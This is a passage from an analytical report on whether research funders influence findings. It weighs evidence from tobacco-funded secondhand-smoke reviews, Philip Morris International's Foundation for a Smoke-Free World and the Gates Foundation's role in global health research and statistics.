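Of the 31 affiliated reviews, 29 found no harm, compared with 10 of the 75 others, an odds ratio of about 94. After adjusting for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, Barnes and Bero got an odds ratio of 88.4. Affiliation was the only factor associated with a review's conclusion.

Affiliated authors were about seven times as likely as other authors to find no harm (94% against 13%), not 88 times as likely, as the odds ratio of 88 might suggest. The odds ratio is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5, because only two affiliated reviews found harm. If one more had found harm, the unadjusted ratio would have dropped from 94 to 61. Even the bottom of the interval is a very strong association, far stronger than the link between sponsorship and conclusions in pooled reviews of drug trials.

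The study cannot show that money changed anyone's mind. The companies may have approached scientists who already doubted that secondhand smoke was dangerous, as the lawyers seem to have done with Rothschild. An author could even count as affiliated because the industry had read his skeptical review and then invited him to a symposium. The gap could also have been larger than the study found, since three-quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding and some authors counted as unaffiliated may have had unknown ties to the industry.

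The 10 unaffiliated reviews that found no harm may reflect honest disagreement over inconsistent evidence. *Health effects associated with exposure to secondhand smoke*, a recent synthesis, reaffirmed that secondhand smoke is harmful but still found a lot of inconsistency between studies.

Whether the industry had persuaded these authors or picked them hardly mattered to someone reading the literature in 1995. In the full set of reviews, 37% said that passive smoking was harmless, compared with 13% of those by unaffiliated authors, so the affiliated reviews nearly tripled the apparent disagreement. Reviews are an easy way to do this because they need no new data. Sponsored symposia seem to have produced a lot of them. *Sponsored symposia on environmental tobacco-smoke* found that 41% of symposium articles on the subject were reviews, compared with 10% of a random sample of journal articles.

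### The settlement and the documents

By the mid-1990s, parts of the medical profession had decided to refuse tobacco money. Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* reports that the *Journal of the American Medical Association* urged medical schools and individual researchers to turn down all tobacco funding because accepting it gave the companies "an appearance of credibility." Two journals of the American Lung Association announced that they would no longer accept tobacco-funded papers.

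The 1998 Master Settlement Agreement between the cigarette companies and US states ordered the dissolution of the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR), the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research, an industry body concerned with secondhand smoke. CTR stopped funding research in 1999. In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had violated racketeering laws. Her opinion, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, includes a long section on joint research that the companies' executives and lawyers directed. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* explains that the ruling also barred US tobacco companies from rebuilding the dissolved bodies in any form.

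Tobacco companies continued to fund science by other routes. Philip Morris ran its own external research program, and Philip Morris International later paid for the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which relied on written guarantees of independence. Braun and colleagues counted 3,186 articles between 2008 and early 2022 that acknowledged tobacco industry funding. The yearly number rose from 166 in 2009 to 413 in 2021. More than a third of the 3,186 articles had funding from China's state-owned tobacco company. Chemistry was the most common subject, and public health accounted for less than 2% of the articles.

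The lawsuits also left an archive unlike any other in the study of research funding, in which researchers can read what a funder's lawyers wrote about a scientist in the same year that he published. UCSF holds more than 50 million internal industry documents that became public through the settlement, and CTR alone put well over a million pages online. The archive has gaps, however. In 2004, the court sanctioned Philip Morris for destroying evidence and found eleven of its executives and officers at fault, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

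The tobacco industry's influence on research is well documented because its conduct was bad enough to lose in court, so the best evidence about funder influence comes from what may be one of the worst cases. The companies sold a product that killed its users, and an honest answer to the main research question threatened their entire business. They also coordinated with each other and let litigation lawyers choose scientists.

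## Could written guarantees make a tobacco-funded foundation independent?

The 2006 judgment that barred US tobacco companies from rebuilding their research bodies did not bind Philip Morris International (PMI), which makes Marlboro and had not been a party to the case. In September 2017, PMI pledged about $80 million a year for 12 years, or $960 million, to a new charity, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Meyer (2017) noted in *Philip Morris Pledges Almost $1 Billion to Anti-Smoking Fight* that PMI was the only contributor. The foundation's president, Derek Yach, had helped develop the international tobacco control treaty as a senior official at the World Health Organization (WHO).

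Tobacco Asia's *PMI Supports, WHO Opposes Smoke-Free Initiative* lists the foundation's promises. Its grant terms and bylaws would keep PMI out of its governance and funding decisions. It would have an independent research agenda, own its data, be free to publish and have strict protections against conflicts of interest. The promise about the agenda mattered most, because many grantees of the Council for Tobacco Research had also been free to publish.

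### What the documents allowed

The certificate of incorporation defined the foundation's purpose as supporting research on alternatives to cigarettes, on "how best to achieve a smoke-free world" and on tobacco harm reduction. Harm reduction here means moving smokers to less dangerous products of the kind PMI sells, such as e-cigarettes or devices that heat tobacco without burning it. Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, a page from a watchdog site run by researchers at the University of Bath, quotes the McCabe Centre, a legal center that works on cancer prevention. The Centre argued that this purpose left no room for work on preventing people from starting to smoke, or on quitting without a replacement product. That reading is a little strict, since the phrase about a smoke-free world is broad enough to cover both, and the foundation funded some work on quitting.

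The pledge agreement gave the foundation a strong reason to read its purpose narrowly. PMI had to keep paying only if the foundation left the purpose unchanged and worked "exclusively" in accordance with it. After two years of payments, $800 million of the pledge remained, and a board that switched to studying cigarette taxes would have risked all of it. Most grantees have to guess how a funder would react to a change of direction, but this foundation had the condition in writing. An inconvenient result about e-cigarettes would not have allowed PMI to stop paying under this condition, because the research would still have been on the agreed subject.

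The foundation's directors could amend its certificate and bylaws by a two-thirds vote. The McCabe Centre thought they were unlikely to vote to change the foundation's direction, because few people hostile to the deal with PMI would join the board. The same majority could also weaken the guarantees of independence, and the payment conditions that Tobacco Tactics quotes protect only the foundation's purpose.

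In September 2020, PMI and the foundation amended the pledge agreement. The original described the foundation as free from PMI's "influence, whether direct or indirect." The new version promised only freedom from "improper influence" and allowed the foundation to exchange information with PMI to advance its purpose. BMJ's *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, a 2021 post by the tobacco researchers Joanna Cohen, Anna Gilmore and others, argues that the change made the foundation's lack of independence clear. The wording alone doesn't prove that PMI interfered, and a body with one donor could probably never escape all indirect influence. But outsiders can check compliance with a ban on contact far more easily than they can judge whether a conversation was improper.

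According to Tobacco Tactics, the amended agreement also cut PMI's total pledge from $960 million to about $530 million. PMI would now pay $45 million in each of 2020 and 2021 and $35 million a year from 2022 to 2029. It then paid $40 million in 2021 and $17.5 million in 2022, the minimum for that year. The twelve-year pledge lasted only three years in its original form, so it gave the foundation less protection against renewal risk than it had seemed to. PMI may have had ordinary business reasons for the cut, but it showed the foundation that its only donor could halve its income.

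### The Cohen criteria

In 2007, 30 researchers, advocates and funders met in Austin, Texas, to discuss whether any arrangement could make tobacco money acceptable for research. Some participants took such money, and others thought that tobacco control researchers never should. Cohen, Zeller and colleagues followed up in 2009 with eight criteria, published in *Criteria for evaluating tobacco control research funding programs*, and applied them to four funding models: a dedicated tobacco tax or license fee, court-ordered payments, voluntary payments through an independent third party, and voluntary payments straight to universities. They found that the most acceptable models were also the hardest to set up.

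The foundation followed the third model. Cohen and colleagues warned that this model had failed repeatedly, usually because the industry controlled the third party or the barriers between them were weak. They required that the third party not depend solely on the tobacco industry for its existence, a condition the foundation failed to meet from the start.

The foundation nevertheless said that it had put the criteria into practice, and Cohen publicly disagreed. *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World after two years* (Etter, 2020) gives a less partisan account. Etter, a researcher at the University of Geneva with no declared competing interests, read the foundation's documents and tax returns and interviewed Yach, three board members, three grantees and six outside experts. The table compares the criteria with Etter's findings and the clauses above.

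| Criterion | How the foundation measured up |
|---|---|
| Transparent and independent selection | Published little about how it chose grants, and stopped publishing board minutes after May 2019 |
| Competition for grants | Funded about a third of applications, but gave outsiders little information about the process |
| Data ownership and freedom to publish | Promised both; two grantees reported no interference from the foundation |
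| Independent research agenda | Agreed its purpose with PMI, which could stop paying if it changed |
| Independent governance | Directors had no earlier ties to PMI, but PMI selected the president, who led the search for them |
| Protection against conflicts of interest | Bylaws did not say which ties to the industry were unacceptable |
| Little public relations gain for the industry | Disputed; press coverage was overwhelmingly negative |
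| Feasibility | Met, since PMI was willing to pay |

The foundation did best on freedom to publish, which is easy to write into a contract, and worst on its agenda. Yach had negotiated the foundation's purpose with PMI in private while the company was paying him, so they made the most important decision about the research before any of the safeguards existed. Two outside analyses of the governing documents reached similar conclusions. One was the McCabe Centre's. The other found "multiple loopholes," particularly in the conflict-of-interest rules, and concluded that the foundation could not be considered independent.

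### What the foundation produced

In *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*, Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023) examined what the foundation did with its money. They monitored its website, grantees, publications and press coverage from September 2017 to September 2021 and collected more than 700 items. They compared these with a list Legg and Gilmore had helped compile of strategies that tobacco, drug, fossil fuel and other companies have used to influence science.

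They found marked similarities. The foundation had funded all seven types of "safe" research on the list, which help an industry by, for example, blaming individuals or presenting its products as the solution. One survey asked people about personal motives for smoking, such as whether they smoked after meals or with coffee, but not about influences such as cigarette advertising.

The evidence about publishing is more damaging. Several literature reviews relied on industry-funded studies without disclosing who had funded them. On a platform where authors invite their own reviewers, the foundation invited one of its grantees, who gave a wholly positive review and declared no conflict of interest. In 2020, the journal *Drugs and Alcohol Today* published nine articles by the foundation's staff and grantees on the WHO tobacco treaty. Both the editor-in-chief and the guest editor had financial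 links to the foundation. The publisher later attached an expression of concern to all nine articles.

These disclosure failures would be a problem whatever the studies found. The comparison with past industry strategies is weaker evidence, because Legg and colleagues had no comparison group, such as publicly funded harm reduction research. Their list also counts research on making tobacco use less harmful as "safe", so a careful and correct study of whether e-cigarettes help smokers would qualify. They do not claim that the foundation or its grantees intended to help the industry, and they do not conclude whether the newer products reduce harm.

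Legg and Gilmore's funder also had a position on the tobacco industry. Bloomberg Philanthropies supported their work through a program that monitors the industry, and a Bloomberg official said the launch of the PMI-funded foundation had helped prompt that program. Bloomberg has no competing product to sell, but readers who discount research because PMI paid for it should at least note that Bloomberg funded the critics.

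Lourdes Liz, a former employee who had run the foundation's digital and social media, made more direct allegations. She sued the foundation in January 2021, accusing it in court documents of coordinating with the industry and working to increase PMI's profits. The foundation asked the court to dismiss the case, and the parties settled that June, so no court ruled on whether the claims were true.

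### The case for the foundation

The scientific case for studying harm reduction is strong. Burning causes the vast majority of the harm from tobacco, and Etter judged that replacing cigarettes with products that do not burn would almost certainly improve public health. Established policies such as taxes and advertising bans had worked slowly in some countries. By late 2019, the foundation had approved 90 grants worth $156 million. Few other funders supported harm reduction research on this scale, and Yach said he had turned to the tobacco industry after failing to raise enough money elsewhere.

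Yach and the board members told Etter that PMI did not interfere with grants or management. Grantees likewise said that the foundation did not interfere. They had just received large sums and so had reasons to say this, but their account is plausible because PMI had little need to interfere with researchers whose subject already suited its interests.

Yach described the relationship as a "confluence of interest" between PMI and public health. Their interests do partly overlap: if heated tobacco is much safer than cigarettes, accurate research showing that will help both smokers and PMI. But PMI gains when a smoker switches to its devices and loses when the same smoker quits nicotine. A foundation that mostly studies switching can therefore give governments a lopsided picture of their options, even if all the research it publishes is sound.

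The argument that the foundation filled a gap in poorer countries is less convincing. Tobacco Tactics calculates from the foundation's tax returns that, in 2020–2022, an average of 8% of its available funding went to organizations in low- and middle-income countries and 85% to those in the US, UK and EU.

### WHO's refusal

WHO announced in 2017 that it would not partner with the foundation and urged governments to do the same. It accepted that harm reduction raised unanswered questions but argued that tobacco companies should not fund the research to answer them. The tobacco treaty also obliges its members to protect health policy from the industry's interests. In early 2019 the foundation proposed working together, and WHO's director-general refused again, according to *Public health round-up*. *Heated tobacco products* recounts that the deans of 17 public health schools in the US and Canada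 had already ruled out collaboration. The Bangladeshi charity BRAC returned its grant.

The boycott denied PMI some of the respectability that earlier cigarette companies had gained from funding well-regarded scientists. It also had drawbacks. Four directors had left by late 2019, and Etter's interviewees said harassment was one reason. The foundation withheld the names of individual grantees, reportedly to protect them, which made the foundation harder to scrutinize.

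Etter also noticed that the prospect of harassment deterred most experienced tobacco researchers from applying, which left newcomers and people already comfortable with industry money. PMI did not have to arrange this selection effect. The foundation's opponents probably made its research less representative of the field by refusing to take part, even if they were right to refuse.

### The final payment

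PMI and the foundation ended the pledge in September 2023. PMI paid a final $122.5 million, on top of $17.5 million that July. At the rate agreed in 2020, the foundation could have received up to $210 million over the six remaining years. Tobacco Tactics' *Global Action to End Smoking* puts PMI's payments between 2017 and 2023 at $407 million, or 42% of the original pledge.

Cliff Douglas, a veteran tobacco control advocate, became president at the same time and promised to take no more industry money. He said he had made PMI "throw the money over the wall, turn around, and walk away," according to Vaping Post's *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World Unveils New Name, Logo and Website* (2024). In May 2024, the foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking. WHO repeated its refusal the following month.

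The lump sum removed most of PMI's direct leverage, because the company cannot withhold money it has already handed over. Corporate Accountability's *Once a front group, always a front group* (2023), which dismisses the split because PMI created the foundation, misses this change in incentives but is right that PMI's earlier choices still matter. PMI had spent six years funding an organization whose staff, grantees and reputation were built around harm reduction. Such an organization can keep doing work that suits PMI because its people believe in it, even if they have no fear of the company.

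Its activities since the split fit that description. It kept its existing grants and filed a brief in a US Supreme Court case on the regulation of flavored e-cigarettes. Génération Sans Tabac's *United States* reports that it funds the publisher of *Filter*, a harm reduction magazine that PMI and British American Tobacco also support. None of this shows whether anyone at PMI still influences its decisions. A better test would be whether the organization pays for studies that could hurt sales of heated tobacco and publishes the results if they are unfavorable.

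The new written safeguards also have gaps. Tobacco Tactics notes that the 2024 bylaws do not rule out future tobacco funding and still permit contact with any third party. The new conflict-of-interest policy requires disclosure only of stakes of 5% or more in tobacco or nicotine companies, although a 1% stake in a major tobacco company could be worth more than $1 billion. In *PMI-funded foundation for a smoke-free world* (2024), Cohen and others tried to apply the 2009 criteria again but concluded that they could not do so thoroughly because the foundation had not announced enough about its governance and decision-making.

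Douglas left in June 2025 during a restructuring. His successor, Heidi Goldstein, had been a senior executive and the chief legal officer at the foundation while PMI was funding it.

Douglas had hoped to find new funders outside the industry, but the organization still depends almost entirely on the money PMI gave it. In 2025, it earned about $5.7 million in dividends and interest and reported one new contribution, of $5,585. Its assets fell from $129.3 million to $115.4 million over the year. At that rate, the money would last about eight more years. If no other large donor appears by then, the organization will have to close or ask for tobacco money again, which its bylaws allow.

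## How has the Gates Foundation shaped global health research?

The Gates Foundation, which gives away the fortune of Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, sells no product that a study could force off the market. But in late 2007, Arata Kochi, the head of malaria at WHO, warned in a memo to Director-General Margaret Chan that the foundation's money could have "far-reaching, largely unintended consequences." *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* (McNeil, 2008) reported the memo.

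The foundation had put about $1.2 billion into malaria research since 2000. In the late 1990s, all funders together had spent as little as $84 million a year, and drug companies had largely abandoned the disease. Kochi agreed that the money was crucial, but he complained that many leading malaria scientists were now "locked up in a 'cartel'" because their grants were linked. Each, he said, had "a vested interest to safeguard the work of the others," which made it hard to get independent reviews of research proposals.

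Suppose a foundation funds five teams to develop a malaria vaccine together. A scientist on one team reviews a proposal from another and finds a serious flaw. If she reports it, the foundation may lose confidence in the whole program, including her part of it. This gives her a reason to soften her review, even if nobody at the foundation wants her to. Reviewers from outside the program don't have this problem, but there are few of them when one funder dominates a field. If 40 of the 50 scientists qualified to review a proposal receive grants from the foundation, the chance that a randomly chosen panel of three includes no grantees is less than 1%.

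The mechanism depends on the grants being linked, because scientists who compete for the same money have a reason to find fault with each other. Kochi's memo, as McNeil reported it, did not include how many malaria grants were linked and how many scientists competed for.

Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health program, denied that the foundation held scientists captive and said, "We encourage a lot of external review." A WHO spokeswoman called the memo the view of one department and said the committees that set WHO's policies also included scientists without Gates money. Amir Attaran, a health policy expert at the University of Ottawa, thought Kochi was "dead right" but believed scientists feared the foundation's malaria chief, Regina Rabinovich, more than the foundation itself. Yamada rejected Attaran's description of her as autocratic.

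Kochi had a stake in the argument, because WHO was losing influence to the foundation. He had also lost an earlier job running WHO's tuberculosis work, partly because he had offended donors. That could mean he was hard to work with, or that he knew from experience what happens to people who criticize donors.

### The dispute behind the memo

Kochi's main example was IPTi, a treatment in which babies receive an old malaria drug at routine vaccinations, whether or not they are infected. D'Souza and Parkhurst reconstructed the dispute in *When "Good Evidence" Is Not Enough* (2018), using documents and interviews with 29 people at the foundation, WHO and research institutions.

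A 2001 trial in Tanzania found that IPTi cut malaria episodes in infants by 59%. In 2003, researchers formed a consortium with foundation money and staff from WHO and UNICEF. They expected to have enough evidence for a recommendation by the end of 2005 and promised to move IPTi "into policy and practice" by the end of 2008. A group inside WHO's malaria department would prepare the evidence for WHO's reviewers.

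So the researchers had promised their funder a policy before they had the data. One interviewee thought their biggest error was the "supposition that the data would support a decision to go ahead." Later trials found smaller reductions, and the average across all of them was about 30%. A WHO expert panel recommended IPTi in October 2006, but new results in early 2007 showed severe adverse reactions, and the panel withdrew its recommendation that October.

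The foundation had lost patience by then and commissioned a separate review from the US Institute of Medicine. Several interviewees found this irritating or thought it undermined WHO. The institute concluded in July 2008 that IPTi was "worthy of further investment," and WHO's panel endorsed the treatment in April 2009. Interviewees said the institute's review had not influenced the panel.

The episode is good evidence that the foundation pressed for a policy. It does little to show suppression, because research that the foundation was funding revealed the adverse reactions, and those reactions changed the panel's mind.

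The foundation also funded trials of a similar treatment for children under five, who receive monthly doses during the malaria season. Nobody had promised a policy on this treatment by a fixed date, and WHO's panel recommended it unanimously at a single meeting in 2011. Stronger evidence explains much of the difference, since the treatment prevented about 75% of malaria episodes and the trials had consistent results. But interviewees also said they trusted these researchers more for not campaigning for their own results. Making WHO adoption the goal of a grant can therefore lead people to doubt sound data.

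### Where the money went

*The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's grant-making programme for global health* (McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2009) covers every global health grant listed on the foundation's websites from 1998 to 2007. The 1,094 grants were worth $8.95 billion, and 20 organizations received 65% of the money. About 40% went to international bodies such as WHO and GAVI, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. Recipients in the United States got 82% of the rest, and those in low- and middle-income countries got 5%. Of the 231 grants to universities, 12 went to universities in low- and middle-income countries.

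Some recipients had become very dependent on the foundation. PATH, a Seattle nonprofit that develops health technology, won 47 grants worth $949 million, and its annual spending grew from less than $20 million to more than $150 million in a decade. McCoy and colleagues asked whether such organizations were better described as "agents of the foundation" than as independent grantees. The National Academy of Sciences, the parent body of the institute that reviewed IPTi, had received $23 million from the foundation, so Kochi's difficulty in finding reviewers without foundation ties extended well beyond malaria laboratories.

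The grants favored technology. More than a third of the money went to basic science or to developing products such as vaccines and drugs, and McCoy and colleagues estimated that at least half of all funding had some link to vaccination. They used rotavirus, which kills children through diarrhea, to show why this matters. A funder can treat those deaths as a medical problem that needs a vaccine or as a problem of poverty that needs clean water, and the two views lead to very different research. But they also noted that the foundation spent 42% of its money on delivering care and supplying existing products, and that it may have been filling gaps left by governments and companies.

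In the same issue, The Lancet's *What has the Gates Foundation done for global health?* (2009) credited the foundation with an astonishing boost to the field. But the editorial criticized the foundation's first guiding principle, that the "interests and passions of the Gates family" drive its work, as "whimsical." Scientists had told the journal that large malaria grants were distorting health programs in places where other diseases did more harm. The foundation declined an invitation to reply in the journal.

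Targett, Alonso and colleagues (2009), who had received major malaria awards from the foundation, replied in *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*. They pointed out that McCoy and colleagues had counted only the first recipient of each grant. In six malaria programs that they worked on, European or American institutions held the grant but passed most of the money to partners in developing countries. This is a strong objection, and McCoy and colleagues had acknowledged the limitation themselves. However, the institution that holds the grant still agrees its terms with the foundation, so the original figures may be a better measure of control than of who benefits.

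Targett and colleagues also rejected the claim that the foundation chose grantees mainly through personal networks instead of transparent peer review. They had found the review process rigorous when they applied, but their applications had succeeded. Scientists whom the foundation had turned down, or never invited to apply, might have described it differently.

*Who's leading WHO?* (2025), a study in *BMJ Global Health*, counted 640 Gates Foundation grants to WHO between 2000 and 2024, worth $5.5 billion, according to the journal's publisher, BMJ Group. Almost 60% of the money was for polio. Strengthening health systems got 0.7%, and non-communicable diseases such as cancer and heart disease, which cause 74% of the world's deaths, got less than 1%.

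These grants are better evidence of WHO's activities than of research, because much of the money pays for vaccination programs. Deaths are also a poor guide to how much funding polio deserves, because decades of vaccination have made them rare and eradication would make the remaining effort unnecessary. CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues* quotes the foundation's public statement that it has "a unique ability to contribute" by taking big risks. A single donor's preference for polio does little damage if other donors pay for the rest of WHO's work.

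About nine-tenths of WHO's income is voluntary, and donors earmark almost all of it. One study placed much of the blame on WHO's member states, which for four decades had failed to raise their dues in line with its needs. The Gates Foundation's motives were far better than those of the Council for Tobacco Research, which had earlier funded the Framingham Heart Study, but both funders gained leverage largely because others refused to pay.

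### Malaria eradication as a goal

In 2007, Bill and Melinda Gates called for eradicating malaria at a conference they had convened in Seattle. Devex's *Gates Foundation shapes investments to 'accelerate to zero' on malaria* quotes Melinda Gates as saying that any lesser goal "is accepting malaria." WHO had set the same goal in 1955 but did not achieve it.

Kochi thought the new campaign could do harm, according to *Eradicate Malaria?*, a 2008 New York Times article reproduced by WWARN, a malaria research network. He believed that bed nets, medicines and insecticide could cut cases by 90%, but that eliminating the last 10% would be extremely expensive. He also worried that governments would hope for a miracle instead of paying for routine control every year. His boss, Chan, supported the foundation, as did the head of the Global Fund, a large international funder of malaria programs.

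The Gates Foundation's new goal of eradicating malaria changed what scientists worked on. KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research* describes the foundation's emphasis on a vaccine that would stop mosquitoes from spreading the parasite. Vaccinated people could still catch malaria, but mosquitoes that bit them could not infect anyone else. Such a vaccine is much more useful for eradicating malaria than for protecting the person vaccinated. The foundation brought about this change by choosing which vaccine to fund, and did not need to influence any results.

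Some evidence suggests that the goal also affected what people said. A week after the announcement, the head of an organization funded by the foundation joked to a small audience, "Go along with it if you want to get funded." When a reporter asked him about the remark, he asked not to be quoted. He then stopped joking and repeatedly said that eradication was his organization's goal. Rabinovich denied that the foundation's decisions depended on whether people agreed with the Gateses.

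He may have changed his mind or regretted the joke, but the episode looks a lot like self-censorship. Others spoke freely. Clive Shiff, a malaria expert at Johns Hopkins, said on the record that eradication was "a pipe dream" unless Africa could end its poverty and civil strife. By then, Johns Hopkins had won $228 million in grants from the foundation, by McCoy and colleagues' count. A professor at a large university can risk more than the head of a small organization, especially if none of the foundation's money pays for his own work.

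### Foundation-funded health statistics

The foundation also pays for many of the estimates used to judge which diseases deserve money. In 2007, it committed $105 million over ten years to found the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* reports that the foundation gave another $279 million in 2017, and objects that it finances the estimates and then uses them to direct and judge its own spending.

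IHME's director, Christopher Murray, had produced similar statistics at WHO and wanted to escape the pressures he saw there. He argued that member states pushed WHO to accept inaccurate data, and that its departments were measuring problems they were responsible for solving. Tichenor and Sridhar (2020), in *Metric partnerships*, note that IHME lists impartiality among its core principles.

The most detailed criticism comes from *History of global burden of disease assessment at the World Health Organization*, written by a rival of IHME who cleared all of WHO's published statistics from 2003 to 2017. He admitted that some countries had put substantial pressure on WHO to change its numbers, though he recalled only one case in which senior managers failed to back their statisticians fully. He thought IHME's independence likewise depended on its director's willingness to resist the foundation.

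IHME's figures sometimes differed greatly from those of WHO and its partners:

| Estimate | IHME | WHO and partners |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria deaths, 2010 | 1.24 million | 655,000 |
| Malaria deaths at age five and over, 2010 | More than 500,000 | Fewer than 100,000 |
| Pneumonia deaths under age five, 2010 | 0.85 million | 1.4 million |
| Childhood tuberculosis cases, early 2010s | Fewer than 200,000 | 530,000 |

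If IHME had adjusted its estimates to please the foundation, they should have been high for the diseases the foundation cared about most. Its malaria estimates were high, but its pneumonia and tuberculosis estimates were not, even though the foundation was funding vaccines against both. This test is weak, since a funder might also welcome low numbers as a sign of success. Still, the errors that critics identified were technical. A WHO expert meeting traced the high malaria figure for adults to how IHME interpreted verbal autopsies, in which interviewers ask relatives how someone died.

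A funder that relies on data to make decisions has good reason to want accurate data. *In the eye of the beholder* describes IHME's main work as producing the comparable figures that the foundation needs to choose its investments. The foundation's needs probably affect which questions IHME works on more than the answers it gives.

Secrecy was a more serious problem. Five of the nine outside members of the team that ran IHME's first global study withdrew because IHME refused them access to data or a say in crucial methods. Participants at a meeting the foundation convened about the pneumonia estimates recommended that both groups run their methods on the same data, but this never happened because IHME would not share its data or software. IHME has since published more of its methods and code, but in 2020 its input data were still mostly unavailable to outsiders. IHME said some of the data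 were confidential. Nobody could fully check whether its estimates were biased, toward the foundation or in any other direction.

### Did grantees hide unwelcome results?

If the foundation's grantees routinely buried bad news, its own studies would rarely contradict programs it had backed. Some prominent ones have.

Children who live near human waste tend to be shorter for their age, and many researchers thought that toilets, clean water and soap would help them grow. The foundation paid for a trial in rural Bangladesh to test this. *Effects of water quality, sanitation, handwashing, and nutritional interventions on diarrhoea* (Luby, Rahman and colleagues, 2018) reports on the trial, which assigned 5,551 pregnant women in 720 village clusters to one of seven groups. Some received latrines, handwashing stations, chlorine tablets for drinking water or all three. Others received food supplements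 for their children, with or without the other three, and a comparison group received nothing.

After two years, none of the sanitation, water or handwashing measures, alone or together, had made children taller. The supplements had increased height by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Latrines and handwashing reduced the share of children with diarrhea in a given week from 5.7% to 3.5%. Luby and colleagues had registered the trial in advance, and two of them analyzed the data separately without knowing which group was which. They published the results in *The Lancet Global Health*.

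The foundation also funded a sister trial in Kenya and was one of several funders of SHINE, a similar trial in Zimbabwe. Neither trial found that sanitation affected growth. *Independent and combined effects of improved water, sanitation, and hygiene*, the report on SHINE, notes that the three trials included more than 18,000 children and that the theory behind them might be wrong.

The foundation then convened an expert meeting with WHO to discuss the findings. *The implications of three major new trials for the effect of water* (Cumming, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) presented the meeting's conclusions, and foundation staff were among its co-authors. The paper called the trials good evidence that these measures had not improved growth. It also said that the results did not rule out a benefit from sanitation in general, and it supported more ambitious programs, such as piped water to homes.

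That conclusion was scientifically reasonable, because nobody had run a rigorous trial of how piped water or sewers affect growth. It also suited the foundation fairly well, because evidence against cheap latrines did not threaten its work paying engineers to invent better toilets. But the foundation had paid for large trials that could fail, and it drew attention to them when they did.

The Gates Foundation's teaching initiative in the United States provides a test of funder influence outside health. The foundation contributed about $212 million to a $575 million effort to improve teaching in three school districts and four charter school networks, mainly by evaluating teachers more rigorously and using the results to decide pay and promotion. It also paid the research organization RAND to evaluate the effort. RAND reported publicly in 2018 that the initiative had not achieved its goals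 for students, including those from poor and minority families. Bill Gates had already announced in 2017 that the foundation would stop investing in new projects based on teacher ratings.

A third case involves a different funder, Good Ventures, a foundation that follows the advice of the charity recommender GiveWell. Good Ventures supported No Lean Season, a program run by the nonprofit Evidence Action that offered poor families in rural Bangladesh small loans so that a family member could travel to find work in the hungry months before harvest. GiveWell named the program a top charity in 2017 after promising early trials, but a larger trial then found that the loans had not increased migration or income. Evidence Action and GiveWell published the result in 2018, GiveWell removed the program from its list, and Evidence Action closed it in 2019.

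These cases show that some funders pay for tests their programs could fail and accept the results. They cannot show how often grantees stay silent, because a suppressed study would not be available to include. Measuring that would require checking a list of every study the foundation had funded for those that were never published, or surveying researchers about their experience with philanthropic funders.

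The cases are also unusually hard to suppress. A team that has registered a trial and spent years visiting 720 clusters of villages cannot drop it unnoticed, and its members' careers depend on publishing. A critical paragraph in a review article is much easier to leave out. In Undark's *The Gates Foundation's Global Reach Expands, to Mixed Reviews*, the political scientist Jeremy Youde described a "Bill Chill", a reluctance among grantees to criticize the foundation. His view is plausible, and the eradication joke supports it, but nobody has measured the effect.

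Scientists at institutions funded by the foundation have criticized it in print. D'Souza, who documented its part in the IPTi dispute, worked at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. The school has received $329 million from the foundation, according to *The Gates Foundation's network diplomacy in European donor countries*.

Renewal decisions could influence research even if every grantee publishes freely. In 2010, according to a KFF news summary, Gates estimated that up to two-thirds of one set of research grants had not been renewed or might not be. Some projects were failing, some had been overtaken by better ideas, and in other cases the foundation had changed its goal. These are sensible reasons to end funding, but a scientist in the last group could have lost the grant despite doing good work.

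The evidence that the foundation shaped research agendas is much stronger than the evidence that it suppressed findings. Its grant records show how heavily it favored vaccines, polio and a few Western institutions, though not what scientists would have studied without its money. The claim that it suppressed findings rests mostly on anecdotes, and several published reports of failures count against it.

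### The US withdrawal and the foundation's planned closure

The foundation's position changed in 2025, when the United States cut its spending on global health and announced that it would leave WHO in January 2026. In 2022 and 2023, the foundation provided $830 million of WHO's $6.7 billion budget, or about 12%. The same amount would be about 13% of the next budget, which WHO cut to around $6.2 billion. By February 2026, WHO was still about $640 million short and was coping with a 25% cut in staff, according to Health Policy Watch's *Want to Become the Next WHO Director-General?*.

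The foundation's leverage has probably grown more than its share of the budget has, because its grantees have fewer alternatives. Salim Abdool Karim, who directs an AIDS research center in South Africa and advises the foundation, told Undark that three US government agencies had been the top research funders in his country. "No one can replace them," he said. A laboratory that once could have replaced half of a lost Gates grant with American money may now be unable to replace any of it.

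The foundation plans to spend nearly all of Gates's wealth and close in 2045. Grantees will have as much reason as ever to stay on good terms with it for most of that time, but the incentive should weaken toward the end. A grantee with a 90% chance of renewal each year can expect about ten more yearly grants from a funder that stays open indefinitely, but only about four from one that will close after five more rounds. An unwelcome paper that cuts the chance of the next grant by 20 percentage points would therefore cost the grantee two yearly grants in the first case and about 0.8 in the second. By the foundation's last years, organizations that grew on its money, such as IHME and PATH, will need to have found other funders, and may worry more about displeasing those.

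## Do energy companies and climate donors change what climate researchers study and report?

Climate researchers take money from private funders with opposite interests. Oil, gas and power companies, like cigarette makers before them, sell products whose sales could suffer from research findings. Foundations that want lower emissions have no such products to protect, but, like the Gates Foundation, they prefer some solutions to others. Company money can make up a large part of a research program's budget. MIT's Energy Initiative has raised more than $1 billion since 2006, about 45% of it from oil and gas companies, according to Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is ‘Embedded’ Across Academia*.

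### How university energy centers write about gas

Burning natural gas emits less carbon dioxide than burning coal, so companies have promoted gas as a bridge to cleaner energy. But gas is mostly methane, a much stronger greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide, and leaks can cancel the benefit. University energy centers publish reports on this question, mostly without peer review, and these reports reach Congress.

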